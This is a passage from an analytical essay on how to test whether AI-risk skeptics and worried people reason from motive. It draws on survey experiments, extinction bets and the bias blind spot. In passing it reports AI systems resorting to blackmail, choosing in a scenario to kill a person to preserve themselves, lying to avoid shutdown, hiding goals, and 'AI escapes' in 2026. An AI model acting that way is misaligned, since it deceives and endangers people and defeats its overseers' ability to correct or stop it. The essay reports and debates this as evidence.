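If ratings vary as much as they did in Thaler's experiments, asking about 100 skeptics eight questions each would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as the partisan one. The experimenter should include neutral questions, as Thaler did with one about the latitude of the United States. Comparing skeptics who work in AI with skeptics who don't would also help, since only the first group has a career at stake.

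The questions would have to be obscure, because a skeptic who remembers the survey result knows whether the source is lying, and her answer then shows nothing about her wishes. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand which messages participants will welcome, and this is easy to get wrong. A skeptic who thinks the field is prone to panic might be pleased to hear that many researchers expect a catastrophe.

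### Paying people to be right

Thaler's test looks for bias in what people believe, but some people say things they don't believe. In surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested whether some respondents gave such answers just to show support for their party.

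In one experiment, 419 Democrats and Republicans answered factual questions. For each correct answer, half of them got an extra entry, worth perhaps 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The gap between the parties' answers was 55% smaller in this half than in the unpaid half. In a second experiment, payments of 10 cents to a dollar for each correct answer reduced the gap by 60%. When participants could also earn a smaller amount by admitting that they didn't know, nearly half of their answers were "don't know", and the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

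Bullock and colleagues use a simple model to explain why paying for "don't know" matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a Democrat gives the one that flatters her party a probability p of being correct. She enjoys cheering for her party by an amount c, and a correct answer earns her a payment I. She will give the flattering answer if

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

If p is 30%, she gives the flattering answer only if c is at least 0.4 without payment, or at least 0.8 when I is 1. But if she has no idea which answer is right, p is 50% and the minimum c is zero, however large I is. She loses nothing by giving the flattering answer, so she keeps giving it until someone pays her to say she doesn't know.

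Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran similar experiments in two nationally representative surveys, paying $1 or $2 per correct answer. They measured bias by subtracting the share of wrong answers that made a person's party look bad from the share that made it look good. Payment almost halved the bias, from 11.5 points to 6.1. In the second survey, a message asking some unpaid participants to be as accurate as they could reduced the bias about as much as payment did.

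Later studies mostly found smaller effects. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarizes political scientist Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies that used payment and other methods. Since cheerleading explains about a quarter of the partisan gap, most of the gap seems sincere. PsyPost reports that Graham reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 presidential election, after which Democrats and Republicans swapped opinions about the economy.

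An experimenter could pay AI risk skeptics for accurate answers to checkable questions they have also answered without pay. If an executive says in an interview that hardly any researchers expect a catastrophe, but guesses that 35% do when he is paid for accuracy, he probably wasn't giving his real opinion in the interview. If he gives a low figure both times, he probably believes it. The test can't show why he believes it, because someone who has talked himself into a comfortable belief will bet on it as readily as someone who reached it by careful study.

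Some of the gap that payment removes may come from shallow motivated reasoning, which a polite request is enough to correct, rather than from lying. Prior and colleagues point out that people who don't know an answer may make a quick guess that suits their party, and that an incentive may lead them to think harder.

### Bets on the end of the world

A bet pays people for accuracy, and two people can arrange one without an experimenter. Nobody can collect winnings after extinction, so in 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the idea of an AI apocalypse fanciful, agreed that Caplan would pay first. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he can spend the $100 before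 the world ends. To prevent arguments, they agreed that Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

The bet is a $100 loan from Caplan that Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives, and Caplan describes it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. This makes it a poor measure of what Caplan believes about AI. If he could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. The promised $200 is worth more on average if he thinks the chance of losing is below about 35%. A skeptic who put the risk at 0.1% and one who put it at 30% should both accept.

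Caplan could prove more by accepting worse terms. To show that he puts the risk below 1%, he would have to accept a repayment of about $131. But expecting to earn 2.1% elsewhere instead of 2% would affect his decision as much as a 1% chance of extinction, so ordinary uncertainty about interest rates makes such small probabilities impossible to detect.

Later bets have the same weakness. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 for $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Colbourn had already made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo, who thinks the chance of human extinction is about one in ten million per year. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the terms. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which Colbourn supports, and Colbourn will owe twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs survive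 2027. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the money. So he would have been right to accept even if he had put the risk at almost 40%, provided he trusted Colbourn to pay.

People also bet for reasons other than profit. One commenter told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would be better. Colbourn replied that the loans available to him might not be much cheaper, and that he was betting mainly to show publicly that he meant what he said.

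A bet is most useful for exposing insincere confidence. Someone who calls the danger absurd in public but privately puts it at 50% should turn down Caplan's side of the bet. A bet can't expose a sincere avoider, because he expects to win. A reasoned dismisser may also refuse, because she dislikes gambling, has no money to spare, expects a better return from the stock market or doubts that a stranger will pay her back in 2030.

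Bets on events that people would survive avoid some of these problems. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if in any year up to 2044 the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Leaving aside other motives, the bet makes sense for Caplan only if he thinks the chance that either outcome happens is below one in six. It shows Caplan's beliefs much more clearly than the bet with Yudkowsky, but it is about how much AI will change the world, and a skeptic about extinction could easily take Karnofsky's side.

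### Writing down what would change one's mind

Caplan and Karnofsky also agreed that the loser must concede publicly within three months. This term would be useful even without the money. A skeptic who writes down what would change her mind, and by how much, can't later replace a failed objection with a new one without anyone noticing.

Scientists who disagree sometimes agree on how to test their dispute before they analyze the data. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* describes a project by researchers who disagreed about whether reminding people to think about accuracy improves the news that American conservatives share. They registered their plans in advance and then combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants. The reminders improved what conservatives shared in all 70 versions of the analysis. But the effect of one type of reminder differed between the political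 parties, and that comparison had been critical to one side's case in the researchers' dispute. If the researchers had been free to decide afterwards which comparisons mattered, either side could have dismissed the result that went against it.

For AI risk, the 2023 forecasting study collected commitments of this kind, along with a probability for each event. The probabilities matter because an avoider can easily make a promise he will never have to keep. A skeptic who says he would worry if an AI killed a million people sounds open to evidence, but he may think this has no chance of happening. He should also name something that he thinks has at least a 10% chance of happening in the next few years and would noticeably raise his estimate of the risk.

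Commitments are good at catching people who shift their objections or refuse to update, but they can't show whether a wish influenced the standard itself. A reasoned dismisser can also break a commitment for a good reason. Suppose the engineer promises to raise her estimate to 5% if an AI system lies to avoid being shut down. A laboratory reports such a case, but a month later she learns that the researchers had instructed the system to play a villain. She is right to stay at 1%, although her colleague may think she is making excuses. She can make this less likely by naming someone they both trust to decide whether the event counts.

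### Stating the other side's case

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether a judge could distinguish its written answers from a person's. Caplan adapted the idea to political argument in 2011 and called it the ideological Turing test. A person answers questions as if they held the opposite view, and judges who hold that view try to pick out the impostor.

To apply the test here, a skeptic could write a page defending concern about AI. Organizers would mix it with four pages by people who really are concerned, and ask other concerned people which one is fake. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the skeptic passes if the judges do little better than that.

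The test identifies people who have stayed away from the argument. Someone who knows only the film version will write about machines that become conscious and hate humanity, and the judges will notice. But someone who has studied the argument in order to attack it can go undetected. Taber and Lodge found that people who knew a lot about politics were among the most biased, and such people might do very well on the test. In the 2023 forecasting study, each side could describe the other's case fairly accurately after eight weeks, but this hardly brought their estimates closer together.

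A reasoned dismisser may fail the test because she writes badly or doesn't know the vocabulary. The engineer might understand why a machine would resist being switched off, but a judge could spot her because she never uses the term "instrumental convergence". To prevent this, an editor could rewrite all five pages in the same style. The organizers would also have to supervise the writing, since a language model could produce a convincing page.

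A simpler test is to ask someone which premise of the argument they deny. Yudkowsky tried this with Caplan after Caplan (2016) asked people who worry about one disaster and not others to explain why. Yudkowsky replied with a list of the premises behind his concern about AI and asked which of them Caplan denied. Answering this question takes less skill than impersonating an opponent. But someone could pick a premise at random, so it helps to also ask them what would follow if that premise turned out to be true.

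### Tests to run on oneself

All these tests need someone else to run them, but Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset* (2021) describes several thought experiments that people can run alone. In the selective skeptic test, they imagine that a piece of evidence supported the other side and ask whether they would still find it as strong or as weak as they do now. In the conformity test, they imagine that the people around them no longer held a certain view and ask whether they would still hold it. In the outsider test, they imagine that someone else has stepped into their situation and ask what that person would do.

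The engineer could ask whether she would still put the risk at 1% if everyone at her company became alarmed tomorrow. If not, she may have been following her colleagues. But their alarm would also be evidence, since they know a lot about AI, so she shouldn't expect her estimate to stay exactly the same. The outsider test may suit her better. She can ask what estimate a newcomer would give if they had her technical knowledge but no shares in the company and no twenty-year career to defend.

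The selective skeptic test has the best evidence of any of these tests. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. They told some students to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students rated the two studies much more evenly, and the usual polarisation disappeared. Telling other students to be as objective and unbiased as possible had no such effect.

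This seems to conflict with the finding by Prior and colleagues that a simple request for accuracy reduced bias. One possible reason is that Prior's participants often knew, or could work out, a less flattering answer and only had to give it. The students judging the studies probably thought they were already being fair, so they had no reason to do anything differently when asked to be fair.

The 1984 experiment does not show that people will use the test without prompting, or that their beliefs become more accurate when they do. Nobody appears to have tested Galef's exercises on people's beliefs about AI risk. The selective skeptic test also depends on the engineer correctly imagining how she would react to the opposite result, and what she wants to be true could distort her answer. She can avoid this by asking her colleague to hide a study's results while she judges its method.

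## Do the same tests apply to people who are worried about AI?

The engineer's colleague puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%. He has asked her about her career and her shares, so she asks about his life. He met most of his friends through a reading group on AI safety, has warned about AI online for years, and has just applied for a job at an organization that studies the danger. He too would have a lot to lose if he decided the danger was small.

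| Source of the motive | How it can pull towards concern | How it can pull away from concern |
|---|---|---|
| Money and career | Safety organizations pay people to work on the danger, and donors may leave if it looks small | AI companies give salaries and shares to people who build the technology |
| Loyalty | Friends and colleagues are worried | Friends and colleagues are building AI |
| Pride | People who have predicted disaster want to be proved right | Engineers do not want their life's work to be dangerous |
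| Sense of mission | Helping to save humanity makes a life feel important | So does helping to cure diseases |
| Feelings about the future | People who dislike change may welcome a reason to stop it | People who dread extinction may prefer not to believe in it |

These motives do not divide neatly between people who worry about AI and people who don't. Many worried people love technology and expect safe AI to end diseases, so they have a strong reason to hope the danger is small. Thaler's experiments suggest that loyalty and pride deserve more attention than dread.

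### Who profits from alarm?

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, attacked people who worry about AI. He compared them to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was harmful, while bootleggers supported it because they could make money selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen counted AI executives who ask for regulation among the bootleggers, since strict rules would protect their companies from smaller competitors. He added that people who work in AI safety are paid to predict doom, and that the public should discount what they say.

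Critics on the left make a related charge. Lennard calls talk of existential risk a convenient way to avoid addressing harms AI already causes. She finds the timing of the executives' September 2026 warnings suspicious because opposition to data centers and AI in classrooms was growing. But she leaves open whether the executives believe what they say, and a true warning can still benefit the person who gives it.

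Ball (2026) argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that its executives "now seem to believe this myth themselves". This is a charge of motivated reasoning rather than lying, since it assumes the executives believe the myth.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Some people also gave up money to raise the alarm. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Some company leaders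 were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger in October 2013, when he did not work in technology.

This is strong evidence that AI companies did not invent the danger to sell products or win regulation. It is weaker evidence against Ball's view, because Amodei could have been sincerely worried in 2013 and started to exaggerate his own importance later. It also does little to rule out loyalty or pride as motives, because someone who gives up $2 million for a cause may gain the admiration of everyone he respects.

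Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun was dismissing the danger years before he founded it, although he was working for Meta at the time. If holding a view before founding a company counts in Amodei's favor, it should count for something in LeCun's. The same goes for Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who was publicly questioning arguments for concern in 2023, before the company existed.

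The campaign against people who are worried about AI also has financial backing. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets from accounts that attacked AI safety advocates and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning in September 2026. Much of the activity came from accounts linked to the AI industry, the White House, and political groups that oppose regulation. Johnston accepts that safety groups are well funded too, and concludes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". But he searched specifically for accounts that were making these attacks, and some had no known ties to the industry, so his findings don't show how many skeptics have a financial motive.

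Critics also question the motives of people who worry about AI. In one online argument, a commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000, and that its donors would probably leave if they announced that AI was safe. Others replied that AI companies pay far more. Yudkowsky said a donor had once given him some savings, partly so he would feel free to change his mind. None of this shows what either man would believe without his salary.

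### When the arguments for concern change

People worried about AI have also moved from one argument to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a detailed early case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) divides his argument into three claims: designers may fail to give AI the right goals (the alignment problem), AI may improve in a sudden jump instead of gradually, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. The jump matters because it could let one system overpower everyone else, leave people no time to learn from mistakes, and allow an AI to hide its goals until it was too strong to stop.

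By 2019, the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace were arguing that AI with the wrong goals could gradually push human values aside without any jump. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values, none of which requires a failure of alignment. Adamczewski observes that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that it was not always clear which argument motivated whom. A few months earlier, Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) had counted at least six arguments, and noted that a person could believe any one without believing the others.

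A skeptic could call this moving the goalposts, since the reasons changed but the conclusion that AI deserves urgent attention did not. To support that charge, the skeptic needs to find individuals who held both positions, as with the intellectuals who liked Napster and dislike AI companies. A field's arguments can change without any of its members changing their minds, and new people had joined who never believed in a sudden jump. Some of the earlier writers may have changed their minds, which is to their credit, and others may have put less weight on the jump than their readers thought.

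The engineer's test also applies to an individual who is worried about AI, except that losing an argument should normally lower his estimate of the risk instead of raising it. Just as she needed only one of her objections to be decisive, her colleague needs only one route to catastrophe to be real. Suppose he sees three independent routes and gives each an 11% chance. His total is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. If one route depends on a sudden jump, and she persuades him that such a jump is impossible, his estimate should fall to 1 − 0.89², or about 21%. He can stay at 30% if he has also found a new route, or a new reason to worry about the other two. But if he finds a new route or reason every time he loses an argument, and it always brings him back to 30%, he is probably working backwards from his answer.

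Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lowered his estimate of the risk from AI. He said in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), that he had found *Superintelligence* convincing when he first read it. After studying it more closely, he thought AI was more likely to progress gradually than in a jump, and he expected gradual progress to give people warning. For example, if AI systems tended to deceive their makers, he expected some to try it and fail before any could do so catastrophically.

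He also doubted that "AI will probably have dangerous goals" follows from "most possible goals are dangerous". He pointed out that most ways of arranging the windows on an airplane leave at least one open, but we shouldn't expect planes to fly with open windows, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an accidental AI catastrophe fell roughly tenfold. He became more worried about other dangers from AI, but not enough to offset the drop. He still supported more work on AI safety, and he compared the classic argument to a mathematical proof with a gap, which does not make the theorem false. But the newer arguments bothered him. He told Lempel and colleagues that many of them came down to a couple of recent blog posts, and that people would not accept such thin support for a claim about climate change.

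This is how a fair-minded person should respond when an argument fails. It also shows that a concerned person can change their mind a lot without becoming a skeptic. If his estimate had been 30%, a tenfold drop would have left it at 3%, which is still far too high for a risk of extinction.

### Does only bad news count?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of using their theory to explain any outcome after the fact, and call their method closer to theology than science. The theory is that training gives AI strange drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehavior that they say the theory predicts, including a model resorting to blackmail and several models choosing, in a hypothetical scenario, to kill a person to preserve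 themselves. But they treat friendly behavior by chatbots as weak evidence against the theory, because companies train chatbots to act that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison everyone.

This looks like asymmetric scrutiny, but there is a good reason for some of it. If a company keeps training a chatbot until it sounds friendly, it will sound friendly whatever its drives are, so its friendliness has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Misbehavior that survives the training is more informative. (Nobody trains coworkers to bring cookies.)

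If Yudkowsky and Soares count their six cases as evidence that AI has alien drives, they have to accept that finding no such cases would have been evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cases like these had a 90% chance of turning up by 2025 if AI has alien drives, and a 60% chance if it does not. Finding them multiplies the odds of alien drives by 1.5, while finding none would have divided the odds by four. A concerned person who would not have become less confident after finding no cases cannot use the six as evidence.

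Barnett and colleagues are open to a similar complaint. They say all six behaviors are distinctly human, since people also cheat, flatter and hate. But people have done so many terrible things that this explanation would cover almost any misbehavior. To make it testable, they would have to describe in advance what an alien drive would look like. They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to attack only when it is powerful enough to win, so they can reply that the lack of such plots so far isn't evidence against their theory. That may be right, but then their theory needs to predict something else that people can check before an attack.

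The same tests can be applied to how readers responded to the essay. Someone copied it to LessWrong, as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, to comment on possible errors in the text, which is engagement, even if hostile. On another forum, the commenter who doubted the founders' good faith called their arguments reasonable, but said they would be easier to take seriously if they came from people who were not running an AI company. Many critics on the left give the same reason for ignoring Amodei.

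### Which arguments reach people

People who are worried about AI might not hear a fair selection of arguments, even if they judge each one fairly. Sempere (2023), a forecaster who takes the risk seriously but distrusts estimates such as 80% by 2070, raises this worry about "which arguments are discovered and distributed" in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. A small, clever community has spent years building the case for concern, and no comparable group has done the same for the case against it. Skeptics tend to arrive one at a time, each with a different half-finished objection, and meet people who have an answer prepared. Concerned people could win nearly all of these arguments even if the skeptics' objections would make a stronger case once developed and combined.

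In an essay on an effective altruism forum, a skeptic calls the cause a "motivation gap". Christians go door to door because they believe souls are at stake. Atheists have no such reason, so someone who waits at home to hear both sides will hear only the Christian one. People who expect extinction likewise have a strong reason to write books, train speakers and answer objections. Most people who don't expect it read an article, disagree and move on.

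The gap also makes anger less reliable as a sign. The skeptics who keep writing about AI risk without pay are often those who are angry about it or dislike somebody on the other side. The calm majority publish nothing, so an observer who judges skeptics by what they publish will see far more anger than there is among skeptics generally.

According to the essay, hundreds of people worked full-time on AI safety, with about half a billion dollars in funding, while almost nobody made a living from skepticism. The essay also predicted that companies might start funding skeptics once regulation threatened their profits. Johnston's findings suggest that they have started, though a publicity campaign is unlikely to produce the careful skeptical case that Sempere found missing.

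### Should language models have reassured people?

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes the clearest accusation that people worried about AI failed to update their views. Researchers at MIRI had long warned that human values are too complicated to write down. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie gets her out in a way that kills her, because he never said she should survive. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person.

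Barnett claimed that MIRI had described two hard problems: expressing human values in a form that a machine could use, and making the machine pursue them. He argued that GPT-4 was evidence that the first was easier than MIRI had said, so MIRI's researchers should have become somewhat more hopeful. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI never to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

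In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences, and that good predictions did little to put it there. He compared such predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

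Another participant insisted that Yudkowsky used to expect AI to grasp human concepts only shortly before it became superintelligent, or afterwards. Some evidence supports this. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". His colleague Rob Bensinger admitted that neither of them had expected AI to become so good at language so early, and that this had changed some of their models.

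So the evidence did change their views, though not in the way Barnett wanted. Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how such systems work inside. He called the central role of language models a small reason for hope. These two changes concern different facts, and Bayes' rule does not require them to balance, though skeptics may find it convenient that the larger one went in the direction he already favored.

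The same rule applies here as for the engineer who sees AI do something she had called impossible. If the difficulty of expressing human values had raised MIRI's estimate of the danger, MIRI should have lowered that part of the estimate; otherwise, nothing needed to change. The participants searched old talks and essays to find out which was true. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no advance statement to cite, because nobody had predicted GPT-4. It would have helped if he had published a probability years earlier, with a note on how it would change if AI learned to understand language first.

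In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4's good behavior does not immediately imply that smarter machines will be easy to align, but he still considers it significant evidence. Someone who thinks the danger begins only when a machine can overpower people could reasonably find it much less significant.

The passing of time is a simpler test, and it applies mainly to people who are worried. Suppose that in 2023 the colleague's 30% included a 10% chance of catastrophe before the end of 2026. If no catastrophe has happened by 2027 and he has learned nothing else, his estimate should fall to 20/90, or 22%. The estimate of a skeptic who began at 0.1% would barely change. The colleague can justify staying at 30% only if something alarming happened that he did not expect, and the AI escapes of summer 2026 may qualify.

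### Are both sides equally biased in politics?

Nobody appears to have measured whether skeptics or concerned people engage in more motivated reasoning about AI. Psychologists have studied the same question about the left and the right for decades. In 2019, Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in which people judged information that either helped or hurt their political side. Liberals and conservatives both rated information more favorably when it helped their side, and to a nearly identical degree, with an average correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

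The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that this was a false equivalence. The topics and materials in the 51 experiments were not chosen to compare the two sides, and some of them would have hidden a difference. Baron and Jost also argued that the experiments did not measure irrational bias, because people with different beliefs can reasonably judge the same information differently. The same objection is the main problem with the death penalty experiment.

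*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tried to settle the dispute by bringing together researchers who had argued that conservatives are more rigid, that both sides are equally rigid, or that people at both extremes are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and removed any that one of them considered flawed. The removed measures included whether people avoid opposing information and whether they judge policies unevenly, which resemble two of the five signs of avoidance. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

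They then used a pretest with 2,012 Americans to look for matching pairs of claims that appealed to opposite sides, such as that the economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. They also picked sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, because distrust of a source can be an innocent reason to reject its evidence.

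Across two studies with 6,181 people, conservatives changed their beliefs slightly less than liberals, by about 0.05 standard deviations, which means the average conservative is more rigid than about 52% of liberals. Political extremism also predicted rigidity, but just as weakly and less consistently. Bowes and colleagues conclude that these results do not support broad claims that ideology and rigidity are strongly linked.

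The numbers do not apply to AI. Liberals and conservatives are two large groups with long histories, and both have identities to defend. Many AI skeptics have hardly thought about the subject and would not call themselves skeptics, while many people who are worried about AI have built careers and friendships around it. Among people who work in AI, the skeptics may have more to defend. Still, the results make it unwise to assume, without evidence, that one side of a dispute is much more biased than the other.

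The method carries over better. A skeptic and a concerned person could together choose pairs of claims, such as one about AI systems that resist shutdown and one about AI systems that accept correction, and attribute them to sources they both trust. Some differences in how much they changed their beliefs still wouldn't indicate motivated reasoning, because someone who is already nearly certain can't become much more confident.

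### The same sign, different verdicts

The same test can lead to different conclusions about skeptics and concerned people if one group is more likely to be motivated to begin with. Suppose the sign is conceding an argument without changing one's estimate, which had a likelihood ratio of 3 in an earlier example. The colleague thinks 30% of skeptics and 10% of concerned people hold their view mainly because of a motive. If he sees a skeptic show the sign, the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, and his suspicion from 30% to 56%. If a concerned friend shows it, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and his suspicion from 10% to 25%.

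He now thinks that the skeptic is probably motivated and that his friend probably is not, although they did the same thing and he gave it the same weight. The engineer might start with the figures reversed, and would then reach the opposite verdicts by the same arithmetic. The colleague would suspect his friend as much as the skeptic only if his friend showed a sign with a likelihood ratio of nearly 12.

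The starting figures therefore matter more than the sign, and they depend on the question in dispute. Suppose 100 people study the argument for concern. Ten reject it regardless of its merits because they do not want it to be true, and the other 90 try to follow the evidence.

| If the argument is | Fair-minded people who accept it | Fair-minded people who reject it | Motivated people who reject it | Share of skeptics who are motivated |
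|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Weak | 10 | 80 | 10 | 11% |

Both rows have the same number of motivated people. They make up half of the skeptics if the argument is strong, because few people can reject it honestly, but only one in nine if it is weak, because most honest people then reject it. So people who find Russell's argument compelling will sincerely expect more of its skeptics to be avoiding it than people who find it weak will. In a similar table for people who would accept the argument whatever its content, the shares would be reversed. Each side can in good faith choose figures that favor it, but neither can then use them as evidence that it is right about AI, because it has already assumed that it is.

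People also disagree about what probability of AI risk to start from. Garfinkel's forum notes describe some very worried people as starting not far from 50% and asking what evidence should lower their estimate, while others, including him, start low and wait for arguments to raise it. He thinks it's unclear how to choose between these starting points. He also suggests that the community worries about AI more than about other dangers partly because AI is so hard to analyze. He says a person first hearing of several such threats might reasonably put the risk at around 10%, with a 90% chance that better understanding would be reassuring. People have since gained that understanding of climate change, but not of AI, so the worry about AI has remained. This would explain part of the worry without either a strong argument or a motive, though it would not make the worry irrational.

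An outsider could get fairer starting figures from experiments. A version of Thaler's test that included both skeptics and concerned people would show whether one group tends to favor welcome messages more, without anyone deciding who is right about extinction. Until someone runs it, observers could base the figure on a person's situation rather than their conclusion. An executive with shares in an AI company and a researcher whose friends, income and reputation depend on AI being dangerous could both start at 30%, and a retired teacher with no stake in AI could start at 10% whether or not she is worried. These numbers are guesses, but an observer can choose them without settling the argument about AI.

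### Is avoidance mainly a skeptic's fault?

Some signs may fit one side better than the other. For example, we should expect to find laziness as a motive mostly among skeptics. A skeptic who never opens Russell's book can carry on as before, but someone who accepts its conclusion may feel obliged to change careers, give away money or spend evenings writing to politicians.

There are exceptions. A fatalist who is certain that AI will kill everyone also has a reason to do nothing, and may avoid hearing that the danger is manageable. Not every skeptic wants to do nothing, either. The engineer wants to keep building AI, so a warning threatens her work more than her free time.

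But ordinary reasons for refusing to engage are also more common among skeptics. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny has little reason to spend a weekend studying it, so even a fair-minded skeptic will often refuse, and the refusal is weak evidence of motivated avoidance. A full-time AI safety researcher cannot easily say that the subject is not worth the time. If 40% of motivated researchers and 10% of the others would refuse to read two careful pages by a skeptic, a refusal is four times as likely from a motivated researcher, a likelihood ratio of 4. So even if motivated avoidance is more common among skeptics, a refusal may be stronger evidence of it when it comes from a concerned professional.

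Such a researcher may have the good excuse of having read dozens of skeptical essays that repeat the same mistake. This may explain Yudkowsky's impatience with Barnett. Barnett thought Yudkowsky was answering a stock character who had made similar arguments many times before, and said he sympathized. The excuse is easy to check, because someone who has read dozens of such essays can name the mistake and show where the new one repeats it.

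Reading too much from one side may also be a sign of motivated concern. The colleague reads about AI every night, so he is unlikely to be avoiding the subject. The engineer would learn more by asking him how many of the articles he read last month were by people who think he is wrong, and whether he can remember what any of them said.

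## How far should a judgment about someone's motives be trusted?

The colleague admits he has read almost nothing by skeptics this month, and says most of them are defending their salaries. The engineer thinks the colleague's friends have talked him into a panic. Each is confident about the other's motives, and neither sees anything similar in themselves.

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) gave this pattern its name. In the first survey, 24 Stanford students read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances, and rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates.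 The gap was smaller, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. Travelers at San Francisco's airport also thought they were less biased than the other people there.

The students did, however, think they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings in themselves, but they rarely notice when they weigh evidence unfairly. The biases people fail to notice also tend to be more embarrassing, so vanity may partly explain why people admit to some failings but not others. *Bias in bias recognition* later found that people thought existing beliefs shaped other people's thinking more than their own, regardless of age, gender, ethnicity or education.

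Telling people about a bias does little to help them see it in themselves. In another of the Stanford studies, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24% of the 79 said they would score lower on an objective measure than they had rated themselves, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of the 76% who did not think they had overrated themselves were no doubt right, since many students are better than average, but probably not all of them.

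### Are people wrong about others, or only about themselves?

A final experiment tested both judgments together. Pairs of strangers took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one person, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the good score considered the test more valid than their partner did. In these pairs, validity ratings averaged 4.53 out of 7 after a good score and 2.13 after a bad one. When asked how much the scores had influenced these opinions, people rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 and on themselves at 3.57.

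The scores were random, so they caused the difference in opinions. People were right to suspect their partners but wrong to suspect themselves less. This suggests that the engineer and her colleague could both be right about each other.

Nearly all of the gap came from the people who had done well. They rated the influence on their unsuccessful partners at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67, while those who had done badly rated both almost the same. People seem to see more bias in rejecting a hurtful result than in accepting a flattering one. That judgment was partly fair, because the unsuccessful people had moved further from the middle of the scale. But the same tendency could also make a skeptic who rejects a frightening argument look defensive, while nobody notices the pride of a person who accepts it.

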